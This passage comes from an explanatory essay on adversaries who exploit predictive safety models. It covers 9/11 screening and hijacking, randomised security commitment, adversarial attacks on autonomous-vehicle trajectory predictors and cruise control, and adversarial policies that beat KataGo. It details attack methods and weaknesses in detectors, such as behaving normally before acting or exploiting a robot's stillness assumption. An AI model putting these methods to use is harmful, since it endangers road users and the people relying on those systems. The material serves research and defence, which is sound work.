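The two papers agree about the baseline. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the standard checkpoint's success rate from 25 to 40 per cent increases arrests under random selection from 29 to about 43 per cent. A group can find a member whom the profile misses, but that member must still go through the checkpoint.

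### The hijackers that US crews expected

The FAA had also approved a way for crews to deal with hijackers, called the Common Strategy, which rested on a prediction of what hijackers would do. The 9/11 Commission's final report describes how crews learned to accommodate hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The strategy drew on decades of experience with scores of hijackings, in which hijackers had typically wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and longer hijackings had been more likely to end peacefully. One FAA official said that "suicide wasn't in the game plan", and the training material gave crews no guidance on what to do if violence broke out.

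The staff of the 9/11 Commission knew of no terrorist who had piloted a commercial jetliner in an attack before that day. A model fitted to the record of hijackings would have given that action a probability of zero, and the Common Strategy was a sensible response to such a model.

The hijackers also began in a familiar way, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *The Four Flights*. They took control by force or threat and sealed off the front of the aircraft from the passengers. People on three of the four flights reported a bomb threat, and on three the hijackers made announcements to control the passengers while the aircraft supposedly flew to an airport. The crews had no reason to depart from their training. The hijackers took the improbable action last, like the driver who merges normally and then brakes.

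The record does not show that the hijackers knew what crews had learned. The closest evidence comes from Ramzi Binalshibh, the plotter who reported the box cutters. He said that when he met Mohamed Atta, the hijackers' leader, in Spain in July 2001, Atta thought the best time to storm the cockpit was 10 to 15 minutes after take-off, when crews typically opened the door for the first time. Atta was confident that the door would be open and had no firm plan in case it was locked, though he mentioned taking a hostage or claiming to have a bomb.

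The September 11 hijackers may have known from training material that crews would cooperate, but they could equally have learned it by watching. Atta and the other pilots made cross-country surveillance flights in the summer of 2001, on the same types of aircraft they later hijacked. Past hijackings were also public, and anyone who had followed them could have guessed how crews would respond. Nothing in the 9/11 Commission's account of the preparations shows that a hijacker had seen the training material. If none of them had, keeping it secret would not have helped.

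Chakrabarti and Strauss took the rehearsals as proof that terrorists were already using their algorithm, but the Commission's findings support a weaker conclusion. The passenger prescreening programme, which included CAPS, selected nine of the nineteen hijackers, according to the staff statement, but selection then affected only checked baggage and stopped none of them. The hijackers had studied the aircraft and the checkpoints, and had little need to find members with a low index.

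The passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 tried to retake the aircraft after they learned what had happened to the other hijacked planes, and it never reached its target. The hijackers' plan had depended on the people on board expecting an ordinary hijacking.

### When a defence loses nothing by being known

The Common Strategy and the motorway car's following distance are both best responses to a prediction, meaning they are the best choices if the prediction is right. A defender can instead choose a defence on the assumption that the attacker will find out what it is. An invented example shows the difference.

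Suppose an airport has two terminals and one search team, which stops any attack at the terminal where it is working. A successful attack causes 3 units of harm at terminal A and 1 unit at terminal B. In the past, 90 per cent of attackers have chosen B. If the airport trusts that record, its best response is to keep the team at B, which gives an expected harm of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per attack. It could instead choose the team's terminal at random each day, with probability ¾ for A and ¼ for B. An attack on A would then succeed one time in four and cause 3 units of harm, while an attack on B would succeed three times in four and cause 1 unit, so the expected harm would be 0.75 either way.

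| Where the team works | Expected loss if attackers follow the record | Expected loss if attackers know the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always at B | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| At A with probability ¾, at B with probability ¼ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Once attackers know that the team is always at B, they attack the more valuable terminal and succeed every time, and the airport loses ten times what it predicted. The randomised plan leads to greater losses than the best response as long as attackers keep behaving as recorded. But the airport could publish the plan's probabilities without losing anything, provided attackers cannot learn where the team is that day.

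Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a much more general result about games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy that may be randomised, and the other player sees the strategy and chooses a best reply. They compare each game with a version in which both players choose at once. Because either version can have several equilibria, they compare whole sets of payoffs, and show that the leader's payoffs with commitment are at least as high as without it. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* reports that commitment to randomised strategies has had many successful applications, including in security.

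The leader can even gain from being observed. Suppose an airport's screening leaves an attacker with a 20 per cent chance of success, and he will attack only if his chance is at least 25 per cent. He won't attack if he knows the true figure, but if the airport keeps it secret and he guesses 40 per cent, he will attack and succeed one time in five.

These results depend on the leader being able to commit. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit to only some of their options, and finds that under certain arrangements they do worse than if both sides had moved at once. The leader also needs to know what the other side wants in order to work out its best reply. This is not a problem in the terminal example, because the expected loss is the same wherever the attacker strikes, but most defences depend on an estimate of the attacker's aims, which is another model that may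 be wrong.

Randomising a system's behaviour helps only if the attacker has to act before he sees the result. An automated car could vary its following distance at random, but a hostile driver who has just merged can see how much room there is before he brakes. For publication not to make the car more vulnerable, it would have to keep a distance that is safe even if the driver ahead brakes fully, and its makers would have to accept the drawbacks of the longer gap.

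### The case for publishing models anyway

When a defence depends on a prediction, publishing the model gives attackers some help. A published ranking of likely targets, for example, can lead them to choose the ones at the bottom. How much publication helps depends on what attackers could have learned without it. Staff of the 9/11 Commission noted that unclassified government reports had "well advertised" the weaknesses of US aviation security before the attacks. Yet in its notes on Boston's Logan airport, where local television had investigated lax security earlier that year, the Commission reported no evidence that those problems had influenced the choice of flights. The hijackers booked heavily fuelled transcontinental flights that left at about the same time.

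Secrecy also hides a model from the people who might audit it. Martonosi and Barnett had to guess the most important numbers in their analysis. One earlier estimate put the chance that the system would select a terrorist at 90 to 96 per cent, but on 11 September CAPS flagged only six of the nineteen hijackers, or 32 per cent. Three more were selected because of their travel documents. Chakrabarti and Strauss had to invent distributions of scores for their simulation. If the FAA had published how often its profile flagged known terrorists and ordinary passengers, outsiders could have checked whether it worked.

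Publication also allows correction, but only if readers notice the faulty assumptions and the authorities act on what they say. Chakrabarti and Strauss found a serious weakness in CAPS using public information, and a terrorist group could have done the same without telling anyone. Numerous government reports had found that checkpoints often failed to detect even obvious test items, yet the problem remained. In 1997 a presidential commission published a report on aviation security that did not discuss suicide hijackings.

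The argument about public trust has some historical support. The same presidential commission wanted the Justice Department to check that the profile did not select people by race, religion or national origin, but civil liberties groups would have had to take the department's word for the result. According to the 9/11 Commission, worry about discrimination was a main reason why passengers selected by the computerised system no longer had their carry-on bags specially searched. The staff statement suggests that a more intense search might have found the pepper spray or mace that the hijackers probably used. Letting outsiders inspect the profile might have eased the worry and kept the stricter search in place, or confirmed that the worry was justified.

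Cryptographers have long designed ciphers assuming that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key. The makers of a safety guarantee could similarly publish the model and calculate the risk from an adversary who has read it. They would keep secret only what they can change each time, such as where today's search team is working. This is harder when people already use the system and its makers cannot change it quickly. If outsiders find an exploitable gap in the behaviour model of a car on the road, it makes sense to tell the makers first and publish after the repair, because publishing earlier would help only attackers.

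## Experiments in which unusual behaviour defeats a trained system

Since 2022, several teams have measured how badly one hostile participant can disrupt an automated system, mostly in driving and the board game Go. The attackers only drive a car near the system or play a game against it, without tampering with its sensors or software.

The driving papers mix two kinds of attack. An attacker can take an action to which the behaviour model gives a low probability, such as braking to a standstill on an open motorway. He can also drive in a way that looks ordinary but makes the model predict wrongly, such as drifting slightly within his lane so that the model expects a lane change and the automated car brakes unnecessarily. A more accurate model could prevent the second kind of attack, which exploits a prediction error, but not the first, which doesn't depend on one.

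### Ordinary-looking paths that mislead a predictor

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of nearby road users and forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) took 100 recorded scenes from each of three public datasets and had a computer alter one car's recent path to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The new path could stray at most a metre from the recorded one, so that a car in the middle of its lane would stay in it. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's averages. They argued that a real car could therefore follow the path, perhaps with software at the controls.

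When the attacker knew all the model's parameters, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions rose by 167 per cent across ten combinations of model and dataset. In 62 per cent of attacks, the prediction was off by more than 1.85 metres, which is half the width of a lane. An attacker who could only query the model did about as well, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the limits on the attack leave few paths to search.

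Paths designed for one model also increased another model's error in 90 per cent of cases, but that error was only 15 to 65 per cent as large as on the original model. An attacker working from a substitute model would therefore lose much, but not all, of the effect.

In one scene, a car beside the automated car kept its lane while the predictor forecast a merge. Under the planning rules of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the automated car would have braked at 12 metres per second squared. That is more than the software's limit for normal driving, and over one and a half times the peak braking of the competent driver in UN Regulation No. 157. In another scene, the attacker did change lanes, and the automated car recognised it 2.5 seconds late. When the team tried a fake lane change on Apollo 6.0 itself in a driving simulator, the Apollo car braked.

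In *AdvDO* (2022), Cao, Xiao and colleagues objected that a real car could not drive many of the paths Zhang and colleagues had generated. Zhang and colleagues had taken their limits from recorded data, and one of their datasets includes accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. In Cao and colleagues' tests, 9 to 14 per cent of the paths broke the limit on how sharply a car can turn. With realistic limits the method hardly worked, raising the average error of one predictor, AgentFormer, only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres.

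Cao and colleagues' own method changes the car's acceleration and steering and calculates the resulting path, so a real car should be able to drive it. The method raised AgentFormer's average error to 3.39 metres. Average error rose by 70 to 85 per cent across four versions of two predictors, and they report an overall increase of more than 50 per cent across several measures. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the paths and on average judged only about two to break traffic rules. However, the attacker in these tests was unrealistically well informed, because he knew the model's parameters and how everyone else in the scene was about to move.

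To see whether wrong forecasts cause crashes, the team connected the predictor to two simple planning programs and ran attacks in 150 recorded scenes. When the car revised its plan every half second, the first planner collided in 12 scenes, and the second collided in 7 and left the road in 23. When the car followed a single six-second plan, the first collided in 26 scenes, and the second collided in 10 and left the road in 43. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes.

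Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of test can also count a correct forecast as an error. The earlier methods change only the part of the path that the predictor has already seen, then compare the forecast with the car's recorded future, which the car may no longer be able to drive after the change. If a driver pretends to go straight so convincingly that he can no longer turn left, the forecast that he will go straight is correct, even though the recorded car turned left. One variant of the attack in *AdvDO* largely avoids this problem by holding the car's last observed state fixed. That variant raised the average error by 15 to 32 per cent, which seems a fairer estimate than 70 to 85 per cent.

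Schumann and colleagues also tried the method of Zhang and colleagues on their own data. The resulting paths required average accelerations of more than 3 g and turns with a radius of less than five centimetres. They attribute this to limits taken from data that included crashes. How often a dataset records positions probably matters too, because a path that no car could follow may look drivable when positions are recorded less often. Moving one recorded point by 10 centimetres changes the implied acceleration by 20 metres per second squared if the points are a tenth of a second apart, as in Schumann and colleagues' data, but by only 0.8 if they are half a second apart, as in two of the three datasets that Zhang and colleagues used.

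An attacker limited to realistic steering and acceleration, and made to keep to his original manoeuvre, targeted the average error of a 1.2-second forecast and roughly doubled it, from 0.115 to 0.25 metres. An attacker who could move positions freely had raised it to 4 metres. Much of the damage in earlier studies may therefore have come from paths that could never occur on a road.

Researchers have more recently tried to make attacks less conspicuous or less dependent on inside knowledge. Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, built smoother paths that join the car's real future path, and reported a 120 per cent rise in average error when the attacker knew the model fully. *DTP-Attack* (2026) introduces a method for attackers who can see only a model's final output.

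### A collision that the predictor expects to miss

Schumann and colleagues also looked for paths that hit the automated car although the predictor forecast a miss, a more dangerous failure than a wrong forecast alone. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, either in front of or behind an oncoming automated car that drove straight at constant speed. The predictor made its forecast at the last moment when the oncoming car could still have stopped in time. The attacker could change his acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared, and his steering by a limited amount, before and after the forecast. He had full access to the predictor, Trajectron++, an open model published in 2020.

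The new path led to a collision in 72 per cent of cases, but on average only 1.8 per cent of the model's predicted paths did. Without an attack, 1.5 per cent of the predicted paths led to a collision, so a car that braked when so few of them did would also have to brake for ordinary left turns.

The attack moved the part of the path that the model saw by only two or three centimetres on average, and the model's predictions hardly changed. Schumann and colleagues describe the attack as deceiving the model, but it looks as though the attacker didn't need to mislead it and caused most of the damage by what he did after that part of the path. Changing a car's acceleration by 2 metres per second squared for 1.2 seconds moves it about 1.4 metres from where it would have been, which can turn a narrow miss into a hit.

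This attack therefore resembles full braking more than the fake lane change. The driver approaches normally and then does something to which the model assigned a low probability. A more accurate predictor would probably not have helped, because the driver's earlier movements gave almost no sign of what he would do. It is unclear how many of these collisions a car could have avoided by reacting, since the oncoming car in the recordings never braked.

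### Making the cars behind collide

In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) attacked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. Their controller accelerates or brakes according to how far the gap is from the set distance and how much the two cars' speeds differ. They designed it by hand rather than training it, and it contains no model of what the driver ahead might do, but the set distance reflects an assumption about how he will drive.

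In the CARLA simulator, three cars with this controller followed an attacker along a straight motorway that was too busy for lane changes. The attacker tried to make two of the followers collide without being hit himself. Every six seconds he chose how hard to accelerate or brake, and the software smoothed the changes in between because abrupt driving might look suspicious. For each combination of speed and set distance, an optimisation program ran 100 simulations, using earlier results to choose what to try next. The program needed a working copy of the controller but no information about how it worked.

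The most successful search found 1,840 runs in which followers crashed and the attacker escaped. That is nearly half of all the runs, if the team tried every whole metre from 3 to 15 at each of its three speeds. The successful attackers mostly varied their speed sharply, so the cars behind had to keep recovering. In earlier tests with fixed braking patterns, the followers usually hit each other at a speed difference of 6 to 9 kilometres an hour, and in the worst crash the difference was 25.

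The attacker's success depended heavily on the distance the controller was set to keep. In the tests with fixed patterns, the car behind often hit the attacker when this distance was under 5 metres. In the freer search, crashes among the followers were most common at 7 to 9 metres, and the attacker seldom succeeded at distances above about 11 metres. At 20 metres per second, the lowest speed tested, a car covers 9 metres in less than half a second, whereas driving instructors commonly recommend a gap of two seconds. The controller kept the same distance at every speed, so the result may not carry over to cruise controls whose gap grows with speed.

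A malicious driver can also cause crashes among human drivers. But Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre that works on one automated car can be repeated on a large scale with predictable results, and that the attacker can be confident he will not be hit himself.

### Training predictors on attacks

The most common defence against misleading inputs is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on their own model and add them to its training data. Zhang and colleagues avoided it because it takes a lot of computation and may not protect against attacks with other goals. Instead, they added random disturbances to the training paths and smoothed out uneven movement. They assumed the attacker knew about the defence. Together the two measures reduced the error under attack by 26 per cent but increased the error on normal driving by 11 per cent. The attacks had more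 than tripled the average error on that dataset, so a defended model under attack would still have made errors roughly two and a half times as large as normal.

Another defence smoothed a path only when its acceleration varied suspiciously. The detector caught 88 per cent of the attacks but also flagged 27 per cent of normal paths, because some ordinary drivers accelerate unevenly. The hidden lane change succeeded even against a model with both training-time defences, because the car's path was already smooth.

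Cao and colleagues did use adversarial training, and call their results preliminary. Under attack, the retrained AgentFormer's average error fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, which removes a little over half of what the attack had added. The price was worse performance on normal driving:

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paths it failed to predict | 28.2% | 35.1% |
| Attacked paths it failed to predict | 44.0% | 36.4% |

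On these figures, the retrained model fails less often overall only if the hostile share is above about 48 per cent. Counting failures understates the value of the defence, because an attacker chooses moments when a wrong forecast is dangerous. But the hostile share on real roads is surely far below that, so the makers would have to accept worse forecasts in everyday traffic for protection they seldom need.

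Training on more realistic attacks helped. When Cao and colleagues retrained the model with their version of the older attack, it failed on 37.8 per cent of normal paths and did worse under attack than the model trained with their own method. A defender who trains against impossible driving therefore gets less protection and loses more accuracy than one who trains against realistic attacks.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still lists robust training among the main defences for trajectory planners. Schumann and colleagues left the question open in 2025 and proposed testing retraining and randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many randomly disturbed copies of the input. Such methods address misleading driving but would do little about sudden full braking, for which the longer following distance suggested in *D4+* is a better remedy.

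### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak strategy

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

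KataGo's neural network gives each possible next move a probability and estimates who is winning. Before it moves, the program uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a "visit", and more visits make the program stronger. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and in those games it used its own network as its model of how its opponent would move.

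The attackers could enter any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but they could not see its parameters. Their program, the adversary, began with random play and repeatedly played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and moved on to stronger versions of KataGo as it began to win.

The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, then passed in turn and won under the scoring rules on which KataGo had trained. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented premature passing and repeated the attack, because the first result could be dismissed as a quirk of the rules.

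The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones that formed a loop. The protected KataGo lost all 1,048 games when it played without search, and 95.7 per cent of games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. An unprotected KataGo using ten million visits still lost 72 per cent. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

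Most amateurs can beat this adversary at Go, but its strategy also defeated superhuman programs it had not trained against. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

### Why playing against itself left the gap

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. There had been good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. Its training opponent always tried to win, unlike the people in a traffic dataset, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that results among strong players of games like Go are mostly consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C.

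Real self-play falls short of the ideal because both players have the same blind spots. If the network misjudges loops, it also won't find attacks on them. The mistake then rarely decides a game, so training does little to correct it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

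Researchers tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of neural network, a convolutional network, rather than in its training by self-play. They trained a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, to professional level, and attacks on loops of stones beat it too. This makes self-play a likely cause but does not prove it.

The Go attack combines the two effects that the driving papers mix. The adversary makes moves that a strong player would probably not make, and these lead to positions that KataGo has rarely met and misjudges. Giving the odd moves a higher probability would not be enough, because KataGo would still misjudge the positions that follow. Driving data have a similar gap for a different reason. As Cao and colleagues point out, almost all driving datasets contain only safe scenes, so a predictor has little chance to learn what comes before a deliberate crash.

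### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it.

They also tried a more thorough defence of their own. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, with 18 per cent of KataGo's games played against the adversary. In each round KataGo soon learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how adversaries fared against each version:

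| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on loop positions | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on loop positions | New attack without loops | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
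| After nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | New loop attack | 512 | 81% |

The attack without loops led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The newly trained adversary in the last row took less than 5 per cent as much as the program it beat, and had never played against the versions from earlier rounds.

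The defences let KataGo win many games that it would have lost, and attacks on the better-defended versions become much less effective as search increases. But an adversary still needs only a fraction of the defender's computing power to win. Almost all the successful attacks exploit loops in slightly different shapes. Human players find these variants no harder to defend against than the original attack, which suggests that KataGo learned to recognise particular patterns instead of the general danger.

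These results are from 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be more robust. A good record against known adversaries wouldn't show that they are, since the defended versions also had good records before new adversaries beat them. A better test would be to train a new adversary against the later version and report how much computing power that took.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend. The rules allow only a limited set of moves each turn, and a program doesn't have to sacrifice average performance to resist attack. Driving is harder in both respects, as the loss of accuracy after adversarial training shows. In other ways a car is easier to defend. A Go adversary has a whole game in which to set up a strange position, while a hostile driver may have only a few seconds. A car can also leave more room, a precaution that has no equivalent for KataGo.

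### The missing tests with physical cars

The Go adversaries played against the actual program, and people reproduced the attack. None of the five driving teams reported a test with a physical car on a track or a road. Zhang's, Cao's and Yin's teams altered recorded traffic, and the first two also simulated some driving. Schumann's team used recordings from a driving simulator, and Ortiz Barbosa's team simulated everything. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists research on physical attacks against robot planners, but those attacks manipulate the robot's surroundings.

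Misleading driving may be the harder attack to carry out on a road because it depends on following a calculated path closely, although Zhang and colleagues found that even deviations of at most 20 centimetres raised the average error by 86 per cent. A human driver would struggle to follow the path exactly, and the automated car's measurement errors could blur it further. The deception is even harder to sustain. When the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the share of forecasts off by more than half a lane fell from 54 to 22 per cent. Improbable actions need less precision. The drivers in *D4+* mostly needed to accelerate and brake hard, which anybody can do.

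It is also unclear how the results apply to the robotaxis now on the roads. The predictors in these studies are open research models, several of them from 2019 to 2021. Commercial systems may forecast better and may have emergency functions that react to measured distance regardless of the forecast. The experiments also do not measure how often anyone attempts such attacks. In terms of the motorway example, they give rough estimates of *h*(*a*), the chance of a collision given the attacker's action, but no estimate of the hostile share. Researchers could improve the estimates of *h*(*a*) by testing a production car on a closed track behind a soft dummy vehicle that takes the attacker's place.

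## Telling a deliberate attacker from a careless person

If an automated car could recognise a hostile driver before he acted, it could keep a long gap from him and drive normally around everyone else. It cannot observe his intention, so it would have to infer it from how he drives. The useful quantity is how much more probable his driving is if he is hostile than if he is ordinary. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds of hostility by multiplication:

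odds after the observation = odds before × *P*(observation if hostile) ÷ *P*(observation if ordinary)

### One flagged driver in 11,000

Suppose one driver in a million is hostile. A detector flags drivers who show a warning sign, such as merging much closer than necessary. The sign appears in 90 per cent of hostile drivers and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Among a million drivers, the detector will flag about 10,000 ordinary ones and has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the hostile one. So even with a likelihood ratio of 90, only about one flagged driver in 11,000 is hostile.

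To reach even odds, the car would need a likelihood ratio of a million. Three independent signs with a ratio of 90 each would come close, since 90 × 90 × 90 is 729,000, and a driver who showed all three would have a 42 per cent chance of being hostile. Real signs are seldom independent. A driver who is late for work may merge closely, speed and brake sharply, all for the same reason, so the second and third signs add much less evidence than the first. Braking to a standstill on an open road gives a ratio of about a million in the motorway example, but by then the attack has started.

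Whether a weak flag is useful depends on what the car does with it. If the makers reported every flagged driver to the police, they would accuse about 11,000 innocent people for each hostile one. If the car only lengthened its gap, which would take five seconds per flagged driver, the fleet would lose about 14 hours for every million merges. That delay seems worthwhile because the car would usually be further back when the one hostile driver braked, and he would otherwise cause a serious collision half the time.

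The detector works only while hostile drivers keep showing the sign. Only 1 per cent of ordinary drivers show it, and that rate should stay fairly stable because they have never heard of the detector. The 90 per cent rate among hostile drivers could drop, since they may be trying to avoid detection. Once they learn what the detector looks for, they can merge as politely as other drivers, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1 or below.

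Research on recognising malicious drivers has made little progress in telling them from careless ones. Li, Hua and Sun (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, estimate the probability that an oncoming car is behaving maliciously as it turns left across an automated car's path. They calculate this from the other car's position and speed, using a network of conditional probabilities learned from past data. The higher the estimate, the less reward the automated car receives in training for accelerating. In a simulation where the other car arrived 10 per cent above the speed limit and did not give way, the automated car slowed to about 2.5 metres a second, whereas the simplest version of the system almost stopped.

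We learn little from this improvement in smoothness about telling hostile drivers from careless ones. Li and colleagues count speeding and accelerating out of turn as malicious, but many commuters do these things when they are late. The malicious driver in their simulation values speed but, at any given distance, still prefers more time before a collision, so he resembles a driver in a hurry more than one who wants to crash. They also assume that the cars exchange their positions and speeds by radio, but a hostile driver could send false data or none.

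### Predictors that widen when a person stops fitting the model

A robot can respond to odd behaviour without deciding what caused it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built a predictor that keeps checking how well its model describes the person in front of it. The model assumes that people mostly choose actions that serve their goal:

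*P*(action) is proportional to exp(β × *Q*(action))

Here *Q* measures how well an action serves the goal. For someone walking to a known place, it is higher the shorter the remaining route. When β is large, the model expects the person to take almost exactly the best route, and when β is near zero it treats all directions as equally likely. Cognitive scientists often read β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac's team reads it as the robot's confidence in its own model, and updates it after each observed action:

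new belief in a value of β is proportional to old belief × *P*(observed action under that value)

This is the same likelihood comparison, but between "the model fits" and "the model doesn't fit" instead of "ordinary" and "hostile". Suppose the robot considers only a high and a low β and is 90 per cent sure of the high one. The person then sidesteps, which has a probability of 0.02 under the high value and 0.2 under the low one. The odds in favour of the high value fall from 9 to 0.9, and a second sidestep reduces them to 0.09, leaving the robot only about 8 per cent sure of the high value. Its prediction spreads out, so it keeps further away. The actual system uses about ten values of β and moves its beliefs back towards equal probabilities between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

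The robot becomes more cautious around anyone who behaves oddly, whether they are drunk, lost or malicious. It therefore doesn't need to estimate how many people are hostile, which avoids the base-rate problem.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying around them. The quadcopter rejected any planned position with more than a 1 per cent chance of collision. When the walkers stepped around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, it almost always kept a safe distance if its predictor adapted its confidence. With confidence fixed high or fixed low, it came closer and took longer to arrive. When the walkers headed for a goal the quadcopter didn't know about, it kept similar distances with all three predictors but arrived several seconds sooner with the adaptive one.

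The 1 per cent limit can allow paths with a much higher total risk, because the planner takes the risk of a whole path to be the highest risk at any single moment. The paper describes this as optimistic. A path with a 0.9 per cent risk at each of 20 moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 18 per cent. The defence is that the robot replans constantly and can correct its path before the danger arrives, but this helps only if the robot detects the danger early enough.

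*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to several robots and people, and demonstrates it with two quadcopters and two people. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers treat the people's movements as independent. They expect falling confidence in the model to make up for interactions it leaves out. Two people cooperating to trap a robot would be a hard test of that expectation.

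### A U-turn seen two seconds earlier

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applied the idea to Trajectron++, the open predictor that Schumann and colleagues later attacked. Trajectron++ forecasts a driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves. When the driver's actual controls are unlikely under the forecast, the method multiplies the variance of the curves by 1/β. β can fall to 0.03, at which point the curves are almost six times as wide. The program then calculates the reachable set, which in this case is everywhere the driver could get to within three seconds using controls from the middle of each curve.

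They tested it on two recorded scenes chosen because Trajectron++ would probably predict them badly. In the first, a car standing in the rightmost lane begins a U-turn while an automated car approaches at 21 metres a second:

| | Distance from the stop line when the car detects the danger | Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ alone | 10.49 m | 10 m/s² | Stops in the junction and collides |
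| With confidence estimate | 52.46 m | 4.2 m/s² | Stops before the line |

In the second scene, a driver pulls out past a stop sign while the cars around him wait. Trajectron++ alone detected the danger 5.83 metres before the line, and the car crashed. With the confidence estimate, the detection distance is 47.8 metres in the paper's text but 37.3 in a caption. The reported braking of 4.61 metres per second squared fits the larger figure, which is a gain of 42 metres, or two seconds of driving.

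These are only two examples, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lower limit on β by hand until the car was safe in both. The widened prediction is also fairly narrow. The "middle of each curve" is the central 7.5 per cent of the probability, so at full confidence the prediction includes only controls within a tenth of a standard deviation of the forecast. At the lowest confidence, the band holds about 41 per cent of the probability under the original curve. A narrow band suits their purpose, because a driver who holds the edge of it for three seconds ends up far from the forecast, and they chose 7.5 per cent to match the size of earlier prediction sets. But a driver who brakes as hard as he can may still be outside the band, even at the lowest confidence.

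Speed used to be another limit. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025) simulate 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. Predicting one person's movement ten time steps ahead takes 8 milliseconds. The paper reports a 300-fold speed-up over plain Python on an ordinary processor, though the speed-up over compiled code on the same processor is closer to 30-fold.

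In a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, a wheeled robot patrolled among up to five people who walked to randomly assigned places. The researchers saw some near-misses, which they blame on tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. Sampling is also likely to miss very rare actions. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of happening at a given moment, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any of the 8,192 simulated people takes it.

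In all these tests, the surprising behaviour came from people who were not trying to deceive anyone. They avoided a spill, changed destination, or made a U-turn at a bad moment. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot at all. Someone who behaves oddly for reasons of his own usually does so for a second or more, which is long enough for the predictor to detect it.

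### An adversary who behaves normally first

If a hostile driver merges like everyone else, each observation of him has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the car's estimate of the odds that he is hostile stays at one in a million however long it observes him.

Confidence-aware predictors help the attacker slightly, because ordinary behaviour narrows their predictions. In the two-valued example, suppose an expected step has a probability of 0.5 under the high value of β and 0.1 under the low one. Starting from even odds, four such steps make the odds 625 to 1 in favour of the high value. If the person then does something ten times as likely under the low value, the odds fall only to about 62 to 1, so the robot is still 98 per cent confident in its model. The drift back towards equality limits this effect. If it keeps the belief in the low value at 5 per cent or more, the same action brings the odds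 to about 2 to 1. The robot is then much less sure of its model, but it begins to widen its prediction only after the first hostile act.

Adjustments that make a robot less timid can create further openings for attackers. Lu and colleagues' robot became too cautious among several people because its predictions of their movement filled most of the free space. They solved this by giving almost no probability to fast movement by anyone the camera detected as standing still. This is reasonable for people standing in a room, but someone who wants to cause a collision could exploit it by standing still next to the robot's path and moving quickly when it arrives.

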